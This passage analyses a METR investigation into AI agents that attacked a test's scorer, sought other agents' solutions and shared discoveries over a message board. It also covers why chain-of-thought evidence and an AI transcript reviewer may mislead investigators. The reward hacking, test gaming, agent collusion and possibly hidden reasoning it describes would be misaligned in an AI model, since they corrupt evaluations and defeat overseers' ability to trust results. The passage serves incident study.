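These counts barely separate the two leading motives, since at least 86 of the agents must have had both. METR's conclusion depends more on a further classification of each agent's primary motive. That motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it did not have time to check the labels carefully.

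The agents' situation provides some independent support. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and many agents were already confident that their task was one of these. They could also produce the code that counted as an answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly. More answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while knowing how the scorer worked could have been valuable.

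That belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the code, so they could have passed by submitting it. "They attacked because training had rewarded high scores" is therefore a poor explanation on its own, because the easiest way to get a high score was to submit the code and stop. An explanation of the attack also has to include what the agents thought the scorer was doing.

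We also cannot conclude from the rewards alone that each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Several did so after deciding that they had already spoiled their own chances, so the sacrifice may have been small. But METR also found many agents sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves.

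The main weakness in the evidence is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. The same model powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without question, and could not rule out that the model misled the investigators.

A chain of thought is also text the model writes, not a direct record of the computation that produced its actions. Open statements about cheating are fairly good evidence, since agents would have reason to hide it if they expected an unfriendly reader. The absence of such statements is weaker evidence. METR rarely found agents writing about how to avoid detection by people, but an agent might reason about this without writing it down.

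METR's August report did not test how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside its agreed scope. Before the investigation, METR had called for root-cause analysis of such incidents, including whether the misbehaviour could be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The report mentions one possible training cause. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board so readily. OpenAI could test this by training versions of the model with and without the collaboration training and placing them in a harmless simulation, where some agents get solvable tasks and others get impossible ones. If the collaboration training was responsible, the versions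 without it should follow other agents' requests less often. If impossible tasks were the main cause, every version should cheat less when the tasks are solvable.

METR could not have run even the simpler half of this experiment, which varies only the tasks. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and METR was never able to query it.
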